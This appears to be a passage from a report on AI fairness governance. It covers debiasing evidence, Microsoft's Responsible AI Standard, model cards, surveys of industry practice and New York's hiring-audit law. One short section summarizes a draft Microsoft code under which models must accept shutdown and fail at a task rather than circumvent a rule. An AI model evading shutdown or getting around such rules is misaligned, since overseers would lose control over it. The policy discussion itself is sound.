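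Yahia and colleagues conclude that effective debiasing has to happen in pretraining. Their evidence only partly supports this, because they studied the ordinary fine-tuning that turns a model into an assistant, which was not designed to reduce bias. Bias that appears early may still change later. It stayed level in their models while the training text stayed much the same, but it changed in the *Pythia* experiment after the pronouns in the training text changed. The size of the change in the data probably matters more than its timing.

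The benchmarks may also be measuring the wrong thing. The best evidence comes from Görge and colleagues' results, where careful swaps changed the share of women in "male" jobs by 27 points relative to untreated text, but the CrowS-Pairs score by only two. CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet compare the probabilities a model assigns to given sentences, and *Textual Entailment is not a Better Bias Metric than Token Probability* (2025) warns that such measures may not represent how a model behaves in use. *Lost in Translation* (2026) lists earlier findings that many test items don't clearly express a stereotype, that different measures give conflicting results for the same model, and that rewording an item without changing its meaning can change the conclusion.

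Yahia and colleagues had the same problem when they compared 25 mixtures of pretraining data. Leaving out Reddit posts moved gender scores towards the ideal on both CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, but moved race scores in opposite directions on the two tests. Scores for ten models that differed only in their random starting point varied by 3.9 points on CrowS-Pairs overall and by 19.4 points on its physical appearance questions. A difference of two or three points between two fine-tuned models could therefore easily be due to chance.

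Even better tests of association would not show what a model does when it makes a choice. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) distinguishes between a model that can link a group with a trait, one that will state the link when it could decline to answer, and one whose decisions change because of the link. According to its title, the associations do not reliably predict the decisions.

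Finally, bias may survive in text that the pipeline doesn't check. Its word lists leave out personal names, so "Laura stayed at home with the baby" is neither counted nor changed. Swapping pronouns also leaves in place hobbies, clothes and other details that can act as proxies for gender, as they do in image data. *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) showed that training text that mentions no group can still shift a model's social bias. But this is the weakest of the three explanations for these results, because the treated and untreated versions of Small Heap shared most of their other words, and the models' answers about engineers still changed.

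## How Microsoft turns principles into rules for engineers and customers

Better data and benchmarks reduce bias only if someone is required to use them. Inside a company, that depends on its rules about who must test a product, what result is good enough and who can delay a release. Microsoft has published many of these rules, so outsiders can see how a one-sentence fairness principle becomes a list of tasks for engineers. The company describes its procedures in detail but publishes few results.

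### From principle to requirement

Microsoft drafted its AI principles in 2016 and adopted them in 2018, according to its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025). They cover fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. Microsoft states each principle in a sentence, such as "AI systems should be understandable." The fairness principle is that AI systems should treat all people fairly.

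Nobody can test a product against a sentence like that, so Microsoft wrote a Responsible AI Standard for its product teams in 2019 and later published the second version (Microsoft, 2022). That version breaks the six principles into 17 goals. Most goals come with numbered requirements, which teams must meet, and many also list recommended tools, which are optional.

Before development begins, the team fills in an Impact Assessment, a form about the system's purpose and the people it could affect, and named reviewers have to approve it. The team updates the form at least once a year, whenever it adds a new use, and before each new stage of release. For each fairness goal in Microsoft's template, the team lists the demographic groups that may need attention, in order of priority, or writes "N/A" if the goal doesn't apply.

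### The three fairness goals

The fairness goals address three kinds of harm: poor service, unfair allocation and demeaning portrayal. Under goal F1, systems should "provide a similar quality of service for identified demographic groups". Under F2, systems that hand out resources or opportunities should do so in a way that "minimizes disparities in outcomes for identified demographic groups". F3 is to "minimize the potential for stereotyping, demeaning, or erasing identified demographic groups".

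| Goal | Systems covered | What the team compares | Targets it must set before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1, quality of service | Those that may work less well for some groups | Performance for each group | Largest acceptable gap, and any minimum for all groups |
| F2, allocation | Those that affect finance, education, employment, healthcare, housing, insurance or welfare | How often each group gets the resource or opportunity | Largest acceptable gap |
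| F3, stereotyping | Those that describe or depict people, cultures or society | Risks that the team lists itself | None |

Suppose a team is building a speech recogniser. Under F1, it first lists the groups that might get worse service, including combinations such as older women. It checks whether its datasets include enough speech from each group and collects more where they don't. Then it writes down its targets, for example at least 90% of words correct for every group and a gap of no more than three percentage points between the best and worst groups. If the system gets 95% of words right for one group and 91% for another, it meets the minimum but exceeds the permitted gap.

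The team must then reconsider its design, including the training data. It consults a lawyer about trade-offs, because Microsoft acknowledges that "it is seldom clear" how to make them. If a gap remains, the team records any "justifiable factors", such as background noise in the recordings. It must also tell customers which groups may get worse service and how far the system may fall short of its targets.

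The F1 requirements do not forbid the team from releasing the recogniser with the gap. Each team, rather than Microsoft, sets figures such as the three points and the 90%, so a lenient team could choose ten points instead of three. Microsoft removed internal links and examples from the public edition, so its engineers may get firmer guidance than outsiders can see.

F2 works in much the same way but compares success rates. If a hiring program shortlists 30% of men and 20% of women, the gap is ten percentage points, even if the two groups had different qualifications. The team can cite a difference in qualifications as a justifiable factor, but it has to write that down.

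F3 is the loosest of the three, and it covers most of the biases that researchers measure in chatbots and image generators. A team must plan and carry out an evaluation, reconsider the design and inform customers, but it doesn't have to define a passing result. Microsoft concedes that methods for reducing stereotypes are less advanced than those for the other two harms. The weak results from rewriting training text support that view.

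Microsoft recommends tools such as Fairlearn, a software package that compares a model's results across groups and can adjust the model, and red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad output. For F1 and F2, it also recommends using a datasheet to record how well each group is represented in the data.

The F1 procedure grew out of a failure in speech recognition. *Microsoft's framework for building AI systems responsibly* (Microsoft, 2022) describes a 2020 academic study of systems across the industry, which found error rates for some Black speakers nearly twice those for white speakers. Microsoft concluded that its own testing had not covered enough varieties of speech. It brought in a sociolinguist, collected more data, and later wrote the steps into the Standard. Microsoft had adopted its fairness principle two years before the study, but the principle had not prevented the gap.

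### Datasheets and model cards

A datasheet describes a dataset, and a model card describes a trained model. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, several of whom worked at Microsoft, proposed datasheets in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2021). They borrowed the idea from electronics, where each component comes with a sheet listing its properties. The datasheet's questions cover a dataset's purpose, collection, cleaning, use and maintenance. Some bear directly on bias, such as whether the dataset identifies groups by age or gender, for example, how large each group is, what the creator has removed, and whether the raw version is still available.

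With a raw version of C4, for example, researchers wouldn't have had to rebuild the dataset before measuring which groups' writing its blocklist deleted. But a datasheet doesn't make a dataset fairer, because a creator can truthfully report that 80% of the people in the dataset are men and do nothing to change that.

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2019) proposed the second document, the model card, which covers a model's intended uses, test results and ethical concerns. Its most important feature for fairness is the breakdown of results by group and by combinations of groups, because a good average can hide poor results for darker-skinned women, for instance. Mitchell and colleagues were less strict about training data. They recognised that companies might be unable to disclose much and suggested that companies at least describe how groups are distributed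 in the data.

Many current cards do less than that, including Google's for its recent image generators. Unless somebody enforces the template, readers can assume little about what a "model card" contains. Some laws now require parts of this documentation, and Microsoft has published data summaries for several models to comply with a California law.

### What happens before a release

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes a third version of the Standard, written with more than 80 employees from over 30 teams. This version separates core requirements, which apply to all models, platforms or applications, from scenario requirements for cases such as AI agents. A new Deployer Chapter covers AI applications that Microsoft obtains from other companies. Microsoft does not say in this description whether the three fairness goals remain unchanged.

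A system goes to the Office of Responsible AI for a Sensitive Use review if it could seriously affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant injury, or restrict human rights. A program that decides who gets medical care first is one example. Some other uses are restricted, and under the new chapter Microsoft cannot deploy an outside application for them.

Between July 2025 and June 2026, Microsoft held more than 450 Sensitive Use reviews, almost a quarter of the roughly 1,900 held since 2019. Nearly 30% concerned systems built for particular customers. The company also counted nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features, about ten per working day, so many must have been brief. Employees answer a few factual questions about a product, and software then sends them the requirements that fit the product's level of risk.

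Microsoft does not say how many releases these reviewers changed, delayed or stopped, so the published totals would be the same whether they approved every product or blocked many. The report does include cases in which testing led to changes. For example, the team behind the image generator MAI-Image-1 made its child-safety filter stricter, although this blocked some harmless pictures. Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and schedules meetings, refuses to rate individual employees or profile people by protected characteristics. Microsoft chose these examples, and all of them ended in a release.

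The clearest public case of the Standard stopping something came in 2022, when Microsoft withdrew features of its face-analysis service that guessed people's emotions, gender and age, among other things. Microsoft said this was part of bringing the service into line with the Standard, which requires a system to be a valid solution to the problem it is meant to solve.

In the case study of its image generators, Microsoft says the team named explicit violence, nudity and child safety as the main risks. The team didn't list stereotyping, although F3 covers any system that depicts people. It filtered harmful images out of the training data, as OpenAI did for DALL·E 2, but Microsoft doesn't report whether it checked how the filter affected the share of women in the data. Microsoft has added tests for "fair representation of people" to its internal platform but hasn't published any scores.

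### What an outsider can check

Anyone can read the 2022 Standard and the notes for customers, and a researcher can test a product to measure the gap between groups. But the researcher usually can't tell whether that gap exceeds the team's own limit, because Microsoft doesn't publish its Impact Assessments or release criteria. The exception is a gap that Microsoft discloses to customers, as F1 and F2 require.

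Nine Microsoft products, including GitHub Copilot and Copilot Health, are certified under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Certification means that an independent auditor has examined the company's procedures for managing AI risks. This is better evidence that the procedures exist than the company's word, but it doesn't establish that a certified product treats men and women alike.

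Microsoft also worked with ten outside firms on general AI risks and with eight firms and government institutes on severe ones, such as biological and cyber weapons. It reports no findings on bias from either group. Its security centre received over 11,000 submissions in 2025 and opened more than 600 full AI cases. The published breakdown consists mostly of security categories, and any complaints about discrimination would fall under a broad category such as "AI-derived harm".

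### The people who apply the rules

Rules like F1 leave a lot to judgement, so they depend on people who can explain them to product teams. In March 2023 Microsoft eliminated its ethics and society team, which did this work, as part of 10,000 job cuts. Schiffer and Newton (2023) reported in *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, for the newsletter Platformer, that the team had about 30 members in 2020 and about seven after a reorganisation in October 2022. Former members said they showed designers and engineers how the principles applied to their products and wrote rules where none existed.

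Microsoft replied that it remained committed to developing AI responsibly. It said that over the previous six years it had increased the number of people working on this in its product teams and in the Office of Responsible AI, which it kept. Both accounts can be true. Specialists inside product teams may have more influence on a design than a separate group, but their managers also want the product to ship. The published figures don't include the number of problems caught, so they can't show which arrangement catches more.

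Microsoft has a council co-led by its president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, as well as "champions" in the product groups. The company reports that 99% of employees have completed conduct training that includes responsible AI. That figure is weak evidence of how engineers handle a conflict between fairness and a deadline. Researchers have studied such conflicts mainly through interviews.

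### How the rules reach customers

A deployer that buys a Microsoft service gets information about its risks and a set of obligations. The information comes in a Transparency Note, which the 2022 Standard requires for every platform service offered to outside customers. The note explains what the service can do, where it works badly and how Microsoft tested it. Microsoft has since introduced cards for applications and platforms, and published 20 of them between January 2026 and the report's release that September.

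Microsoft imposes obligations on its customers by contract. Its *AI code of conduct* applies in addition to the general product terms. Customers who build applications on its AI services must detect fraudulent users and put strong controls on the application's inputs and outputs. Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service* also requires them to test thoroughly for "undesirable behaviors" and give people a way to report problems. It forbids illegal uses and letting the software make decisions about matters such as someone's job prospects without proper human oversight.

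The human oversight rule is the most relevant one for an employer that ranks job applicants. Microsoft would find it hard to verify compliance, because a person who approves every ranking in two seconds looks much like one who reads the applications. The customer's duty to look for undesirable behaviour is also vaguer than F2, which requires Microsoft's own teams to compare groups and write down an acceptable gap between them. A requirement can therefore lose much of its detail when it passes from developer to deployer.

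Microsoft has a strong way to enforce its rules because the models run on its own servers, so it can refuse or cut off access. Customers who want to use Custom Neural Voice, which imitates a real person's voice, must first apply and describe their intended use. Microsoft doesn't report how many customers it has refused or cut off for breaking these rules.

### A code addressed to the model

The Standard sets rules for engineers. In September 2026 the company published a 37-page draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, which describes how its models should behave. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, called it a constitution of sorts for future models, according to Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026).

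The draft is mainly about human control, which it ranks above capability and above finishing a task, according to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026). A model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than get around a rule. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so there is no evidence yet of how it changes a model's behaviour, including towards different groups. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that a revised version is to guide development "in 2027 and beyond".

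A written code could eventually help make models fairer, because a developer can train a model on examples that follow the code and then test whether it complies. This would be easier with a specific rule, such as not ranking applicants by ethnicity, than with a general instruction to be fair. Developers would still need to check the data, since a model can follow every rule it has learned and still recognise some accents badly.

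### Google's revision and OpenAI's vocabulary

Microsoft kept its six principles and rewrote the rules beneath them, whereas Google changed its principles. Google's 2018 list had seven objectives, the second being to "avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias", and four kinds of application that the company promised not to pursue, including weapons. In February 2025 Google replaced the seven objectives with three broad principles and dropped the list of excluded applications. The new principles mention unfair bias in part of a sentence about testing and safeguards. Manyika and Hassabis (2025), two of the company's senior executives, wrote in *Responsible AI: Our 2024 report and ongoing work* that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead it.

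Anyone who had relied on Google's promise about weapons had no way to enforce it, and the same would be true of a promise about bias. The shorter wording doesn't prove, however, that Google tests less for bias.

In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) studied how OpenAI's public language changed, using 424 articles published on its website between December 2015 and July 2025. They found "ethics" or a related word in only 16 articles (3.8%), 11 of which used it once. The article that used it most announced a new compliance officer, whose previous job title at Uber had included the word. In 2024, the peak year, the researchers counted 7 mentions of ethics, 386 of risk and 687 of safety.

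OpenAI's research publications used ethics vocabulary more often, in 31 of 180 cases (17.2%). Two of the three that used it most had co-authors from outside the company. Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI treated ethics as part of safety and sidelined questions of justice. They call this ethics-washing, which means using ethics to improve a company's reputation without constraining what it does.

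The counts support the first half of that conclusion better than the second. OpenAI plainly prefers to talk about safety. But it has reported tests of demographic bias in documents about safety, such as the system card for GPT-4o's image generator, so the absence of a word doesn't mean the company isn't doing the related work. Raw counts also rise when a company publishes more. Some words have more than one meaning, too. "Policy" peaked at 143 mentions in 2017 because it is a technical term for how a program chooses its actions. The researchers say future work should compare such statements with companies' technical practices.

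### When a licence replaces the contract

When a developer releases an open-weight model, it publishes the parameters, and anyone can run or alter a copy. Microsoft released its small agent model Fara-7B this way, under the MIT licence, which has no rules about use. Microsoft can't cut off a customer who has downloaded such a model. It therefore imposes detailed conduct rules on some users of its models and almost none on others.

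Other developers write restrictions into their model licences. The licence for early versions of Stable Diffusion forbids uses that discriminate against people based on legally protected characteristics, and anyone who passes on the model or a modified version must pass on the restrictions too. Meta's terms for its Llama models prohibit unlawful discrimination in employment, credit and housing. These requirements are clear, but developers often don't know who is using their models, so they depend on users to read the terms and pass them on.

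Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced licences across 364,000 datasets and 1.6 million models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, and 140,000 projects on GitHub, where programmers share software. In 35.5% of the cases where a model went into an application, the application's developers replaced restrictive licence clauses with permissive terms, a change called licence drift. Someone who finds the application on GitHub may never learn that the model inside it came with conditions.

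The figure covers many kinds of restrictive clauses, including bans on commercial use, so it does not measure how often bans on discrimination are dropped. Dropping a clause doesn't necessarily cancel it in law. The original developer may still have a claim if it finds out and sues. Jewitt and colleagues built a prototype that compares almost 200 licences and clauses and could resolve 86.4% of the licence conflicts in applications. Such a tool can restore missing text, but it can't detect an employer who knowingly violates a ban on discrimination.

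## What 161 studies found about responsible AI inside companies

Microsoft's rules describe what its engineers should do. Researchers mostly have to ask engineers across the industry what they actually do, and have questioned several thousand people since 2019. The answers suggest that more companies now check their products for bias and record the results, but that the people doing this work still lack training, time and authority. There is much less evidence on whether the work makes products fairer.

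### The comparison with medicine

By 2019 at least 84 public and private initiatives had published principles for AI. These closely resembled the four classic principles of medical ethics, which include avoiding harm, and the resemblance gave the AI principles some credibility. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), Brent Mittelstadt, a data ethicist at the Oxford Internet Institute, argued that medicine's principles depend on institutions that AI development doesn't have.

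Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and have a fiduciary duty to act in the patient's best interests, while engineers have no such duty to the people an AI system will judge. Medicine also has a long history of working out what good conduct is. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) repeats the comparison and traces that history from the Hippocratic Oath to modern declarations on medical research. Finally, Mittelstadt pointed out that medicine has proven methods for turning principles into practice, and that courts and professional bodies can punish doctors who ignore them.

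Suppose an engineer notices that a program for ranking job applicants favours men. If the engineer says nothing, a rejected applicant can't complain to a licensing board, because most software engineers don't need a licence. If the engineer objects, a manager can overrule the objection. The comparison with medicine explains both outcomes well, but two of its four points are less accurate now. Companies such as Microsoft have since written detailed methods, though they have published little proof that the methods work, and some governments have passed laws with penalties.

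Mittelstadt also thought the agreement on principles was partly an illusion. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020) summarises his argument that principles become more abstract to accommodate everyone, and that a word such as "fair" then hides political disagreements about, for example, how many pilots in a dataset should be women.

### Testing a code of ethics

Computing does have professional codes. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) adopted one in 1972 and updated it in 2018 for the first time since 1992. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether reading the code affects decisions.

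Researchers asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professionals to imagine they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. The others read that it rested on the ACM code of ethics, and saw a short version with a link to the full text. Everyone then responded to 11 dilemmas, most of them based on questions programmers had posted online. In one, an engineer could copy the company's code to a personal hard drive to finish the work at home, or stay late at the office.

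The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions, among either students or professionals. On the hard drive question, 32 of the 34 students who had not seen the code already chose to stay late, which left little room for the code to change the result. Answers to other questions were more divided. On one about intellectual property, 71% of the professionals who saw the code chose the first option, compared with 50% of those who didn't. The team was right not to count this as an effect, because a difference that large can appear by chance when researchers test 11 questions on two groups. But the study was too small to rule out a modest effect.

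The comparison group had also read that the company valued ethics, so the experiment compared a detailed code with a general statement, rather than with nothing. None of the six topics the team took from the programmers' forum was bias. In other professions, several similar experiments have found that a code reduces unethical choices, while others have found no effect. The result still casts doubt on the idea that a published list of principles will change engineers' behaviour by itself. Emerson Murphy-Hill, one of the researchers, called keeping such a code up to date "an admirable thing" in a statement from NC State (2018), but asked what else the profession could do.

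McNamara and colleagues suggest that real cases may influence engineers more than rules do. They gave students a dilemma modelled on the Volkswagen scandal, in which software made diesel cars run more cleanly during official tests. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal afterwards had agreed to write the cheating software, while students who didn't mention it were more willing to write it. However, the researchers did not randomly choose which students knew about the scandal, and students who follow such news may have been more cautious anyway.

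### What changed between 2019 and 2025

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of responsible AI in companies, the latest from August 2025. Two were from 2019 and 49 from 2024. The researchers started with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases in computing and other fields, and then followed citations until they found nothing new. They included only peer-reviewed papers that collected evidence from people working on AI in industry, and excluded those that only tested a tool or studied only government or university staff.

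In the studies from 2019 to 2022, many engineers had not thought of fairness as relevant to their job, and some believed their work raised no ethical issues. Participants in later studies usually knew the main ideas of responsible AI and their company's policies. The most convincing evidence of this change comes from the researcher Vaast, who interviewed the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023. They described a general shift towards treating AI ethics as important. Most other comparisons are weaker because they involve different people at each date.

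Fairness testing also became more organised. In the early studies, engineers often did none, or began only after a public complaint. Some found biases by accident. One study reported instructions to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" rather than to look for harm. From 2023 onwards, many participants described established procedures, and some teams examined their training data for bias while still defining the problem. But several later studies interviewed fairness specialists, who are more likely than other engineers to have a procedure, so some of the apparent progress may come from a change in whom researchers interviewed.

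Early documentation was patchy and depended on individuals. It has since become part of some people's performance targets, and more teams use model cards and datasheets. More teams also use fairness software such as Fairlearn. Before 2022, many participants first heard of such tools from the researchers interviewing them. Later participants already used them and had adapted them to their own products.

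A few studies looked at finance, healthcare and human resources, where discrimination and privacy laws already applied. Organisations in these fields often formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned anyone with the skills to do it.

### Training and time

More than 120 of the 161 papers report that people lack the expertise for this work, even when it is their job. Interviews from 2021 to 2025 repeatedly found engineers who wanted to use fairness software but did not understand how its measures differed.

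Different fairness measures can give different results for the same program. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 60 of the men and 40 of the women are qualified. A program shortlists only qualified people, and exactly half of them in each group, which gives 30 men and 20 women. The program treats the groups identically under equal opportunity, which compares success rates among qualified applicants. Under disparate impact, which compares success rates among all applicants, women are shortlisted at only two thirds the rate of men. An engineer has to know which of these groups of applicants to compare before choosing a measure.

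In a 2023 study by Balayn and colleagues, many participants applied every measure in the software and used the results to justify their model. In an earlier study led by Deng, participants tried to remove bias by deleting the column for sex. This seldom works because other details act as proxies for sex.

Better training would not help people who have no time to use it. More than 120 papers also mention that companies give responsible AI lower priority than other AI development. Fairness specialists have to work within schedules and budgets set by product teams. In studies published in 2024 and 2025, participants said short deadlines had limited them to superficial checks for bias. Managers often resist responsible-AI work that would cost money or delay a launch. Some employees avoid the work for these reasons, while others take on so much outside their formal role that they burn out. Shortages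 of time and money are worse in start-ups, which are often struggling to survive.

Responsible-AI work is short of authority as well as time. One proposal is an algorithm review board, modelled on the committees that approve medical research. Such boards remain rare in companies, and those that exist often have no clear power to make decisions. Without that power, a review can become a formality. Deng and colleagues compare this with American discrimination law, where vague rules led employers to set up human resources procedures. Courts accepted these procedures as evidence of good faith even when employers' practices had not changed.

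Employees have learned to persuade managers by citing the company's reputation, the risk of breaking a law, or requests from customers. In two recent studies, work on explaining AI decisions gained support once customers asked for it, so deployers may have more influence over developers than they realise. The drawback of arguing from profit is that a company that cares about fairness only for the money can drop it when it stops being profitable.

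### Tools that don't fit, and people out of reach

More than 100 papers describe tools and guidelines that are too general for the specific product. In a 2024 survey of over 1,000 executives in the United States and Europe, companies struggled to apply published guidelines because these did not match the stages of building an AI system. Most fairness software checks a finished model's predictions and offers little help with choosing or labelling training data, where much bias enters.

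It also works best on systems that sort people into categories, such as "interview" and "reject". A chatbot's answers don't fall into such categories and could mention any group, so teams find it hard even to define a fair answer. Only 19 of the 161 papers proposed something designed for a particular product, field or stage of development. One of these, Farsight, helps people spot possible harms while prototyping an application built on a language model. Ten practitioners helped design it, which probably makes it easier to use but doesn't show that it prevents harm.

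People affected by AI systems have little influence over them. Companies usually consult users only after settling the main features, often through customer support or general product research that isn't designed to find discrimination. They can also struggle to recruit people from particular minorities, partly because of restrictions on collecting demographic data. Workers who label training data could warn of biased instructions, but they often work for outside contractors and have few ways to reach the engineers.

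The division between developers and deployers makes this worse because each sees only part of the system. Cobbe and colleagues call this limited view an "accountability horizon" in a 2023 paper that the review cites. For example, a company that wants to test its model for bias may need sensitive data that only its customer has.

### Mostly interviews, mostly in the West

Interviews were the main method in 106 of the studies, with an average of 27 participants. Another 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops. Only three observed people at work in a structured way, and two ran controlled experiments. Interviews are good for finding out why a test didn't happen, but they can't establish how often tests don't happen. A count such as "more than 120 papers" shows how many papers mention a problem, not how many companies have it.

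Only nine papers included participants from Asia. American participants appear in about 80% of the studies according to one passage of the review and 38% according to another. Most of the research concerns older kinds of AI that make predictions or classify things, and Deng and colleagues don't know how far it applies to generative AI. They call for research inside companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

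Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft, and all nine have published studies of the kind they were reviewing. This gives them access and experience, but also an interest in showing that the field has made progress. They criticize companies bluntly, so deliberate flattery is unlikely. The more serious problem is that they had to rely on what employees chose to tell researchers.

### What engineers record and automate

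Researchers can partly check interviews against software records. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of machine-learning operations, the engineering work of releasing, running and updating models. One of these studies examined 85 open-source projects that used software for fairness, privacy or explaining a model's decisions. The projects' logs mostly recorded technical information, such as training scores and settings, and rarely included fairness measures or results for different groups.

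If a deployed system keeps no such record, nobody can later determine whether it treated men and women differently in a given month. This finding seems to conflict with the interviews that described fairness testing as routine. However, some of the 85 projects used only privacy or explanation software and may have had no fairness results to log. Open-source projects may also differ from commercial products, and engineers can keep test results somewhere other than a log.

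Another study in the review covered 53,925 open-source projects and found that many more had adopted simple tools for tracking experiments than tools for checking a model after release. The tracking tools take little effort to install and help programmers immediately, whereas checking a released model often requires them to rebuild part of the system.

Researchers have designed ways to automate the checks. In one approach, called policy as code, engineers write a requirement as a rule that a program can apply. Suppose a company permits a gap of at most three percentage points between groups. Each time an engineer submits a new version of the model, the program measures the gap, saves the result and blocks the release if the gap is too large or the test is missing. Some designs apply stricter rules to riskier systems and require a person to approve them. An automatic block would be harder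 to ignore than a written rule, but someone still has to set the three-point limit and decide who can override the block.

Continuous monitoring has its own problems. Engineers who receive too many alerts, with no explanation of what went wrong, may ignore them or switch them off. Some fairness measures also need information that arrives late or not at all. A hospital can't easily tell whether a warning was right if doctors acted on it and prevented the harm. An employer seldom learns how well a rejected applicant would have done the job, so it may be unable to calculate the fairness measure called equal opportunity.

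Most of the systems in the review by Nirujan and colleagues are prototypes or designs, and few papers tested one for long in a real company, so the review is better evidence of what engineers could automate than of what companies have automated. Another team might also have selected a noticeably different set of papers. When two reviewers independently judged which of 455 full papers to include, their agreement was only slightly better than chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.28), and they settled the disagreements by discussion.

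### A survey in 43 countries

Baldwin, Ghanavati and Wörsdörfer (2025) surveyed a wider range of people in August and September 2024 for *Understanding Ethical Practices in AI*. They recruited 276 participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and 138 through online forums. Of the 414 participants, 307 had experience developing AI, and 68% of those 307 reported that they "always" or "often" considered ethical principles in their work.

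About 60 managers described what their companies did. Sixty per cent reported ethics training, the same share reported guidelines, and 52% reported regular audits of AI systems. People in programming and data science jobs chose from a list of ways to reduce bias:

| Method | Share using it |
|---|---|
| Evaluating the model's results | 60% |
| Including diverse and representative training data | 49% |
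| Regular audits and testing | 44% |
| Regular data cleaning | 43% |
| Algorithms designed to reduce bias | 28% |

Four in ten answers did not include even the most common method, checking the results. Actual use may be lower than reported, since people tend to exaggerate their good habits. "Data cleaning" can also mean anything from deleting duplicates to balancing groups, and cleaning can itself introduce bias, as C4's blocklist showed. One AI researcher admitted to lying in papers' ethics statements by repeating the same two sentences saying there was no risk.

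The survey's findings on Europe also differ from those of Deng and colleagues. Their review found that European practitioners are consistently more aware of responsible AI, often because of EU law. In the survey, Europeans reported less familiarity than North Americans with most principles, with privacy the main exception. That difference was not statistically significant after Baldwin and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, so it makes the review's claim look less certain but doesn't refute it. Although the survey covered 43 countries, only 16 participants worked in Asia, so it provides little evidence about practice there.

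### Is there really a gap?

Most of this research describes a gap between principles and practice and recommends closing it with better training, tools or management. In *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) object that this treats a principle as complete before the work starts, so that engineers either follow it or fall short. They argue that people work out what a principle requires when they face particular data, users and problems, and that the experience changes how they understand it. They build on work by Ruster and Davis, who wrote *The Gaps that Never Were* (2025).

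Their evidence comes from 14 interviews with people who design or oversee AI for fighting human trafficking. Nearly everyone in this field wants to stop exploitation, so a lack of good intentions can't explain why they act differently. One participant's organisation had built a chatbot for possible victims. Its designers assumed that an abuser could be looking over the user's shoulder, so it has no accounts, doesn't collect IP addresses and includes a button for leaving quickly. An investigator who searched the dark web for traffickers took nearly the opposite view, that privacy meant keeping the collected data secure and that people who exploited others had no right to privacy. Both had already thought about privacy, so a course on its importance would not have made them agree.

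Do-Ngoc and Carmel identify four points at which a concern can fail to lead to change. People may not notice it, as when a participant who looked for traffickers in visa and travel records had almost nothing to say about the risk of profiling by nationality. They may notice it but give something else priority. They may want to act but lack the money or authority, or they may decide that it's someone else's responsibility. Finally, they may build a solution that others don't adopt. One participant objected that a system for police and border agencies could never rate a man as highly vulnerable if it gave priority only to women and children. The participant developed a different model, but few people adopted it.

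This account explains why sincere people following the same principle build systems that treat groups differently, which the idea of a gap explains poorly. It also applies when engineers choose a target for a dataset, because they must decide what fairness means before they can measure it. Each of the four points needs a different remedy. For example, more money won't help a team that hasn't noticed a problem, and training won't help one that has noticed but can't act.

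It explains other failures less well. An engineer who skips a bias test to meet a deadline, knowing the product needs one, has not reached a new understanding of fairness. "Gap" is a reasonable word for that, and the studies of company life contain many such cases. The 14 interviews contain some too, as two participants wanted to involve the people affected but lacked the means. The researchers spoke to no survivors of trafficking and did not observe the systems in use, so they can't show which understanding of responsibility led to better results.

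They also don't provide a way to tell a thoughtful interpretation of a principle from a convenient one. The investigator and the chatbot's designers had both worked out what privacy meant through practice, so an outsider who thinks one of them is wrong needs some other standard to judge by. Do-Ngoc and Carmel recommend that teams write down the concerns they raised, the trade-offs they made and the options they rejected, including data they decided not to collect. Someone could check whether this was done, so in practice their advice is closer to that of the researchers they criticise than their argument suggests.

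## Hiring software: New York City's audit law and the Workday lawsuit

Companies mostly decide for themselves whether to test their software for bias and whether to publish the results. American law limits that freedom for hiring software. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to have certain hiring programs audited every year. In a California court, rejected job applicants are suing a developer, Workday, under discrimination laws that long predate its software. The city's law has produced few published audits and has rarely been enforced. The lawsuit has survived several attempts to end it, but no court has ruled on whether Workday's software discriminates.

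### Which tools need an audit

New York's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024). It applies to "automated employment decision tools", which use machine learning, statistics or similar methods to assess people for a job or promotion. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, and its *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) explains that screening counts as well as the final decision. Searching a bank of old résumés for people to invite to apply does not count, because those people haven't applied for the job. The law covers only jobs linked to an office in the city.

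For the law to apply, a tool must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, which the city defined narrowly. The employer has to rely on the tool's score alone, give it more weight than any other criterion, or use it to overrule other conclusions. If two employers interview applicants and rank them with the same program, one that gives the ranking 51% of the weight needs an audit, while one that gives it 49% does not. Applicants have no way of knowing which weighting an employer uses.

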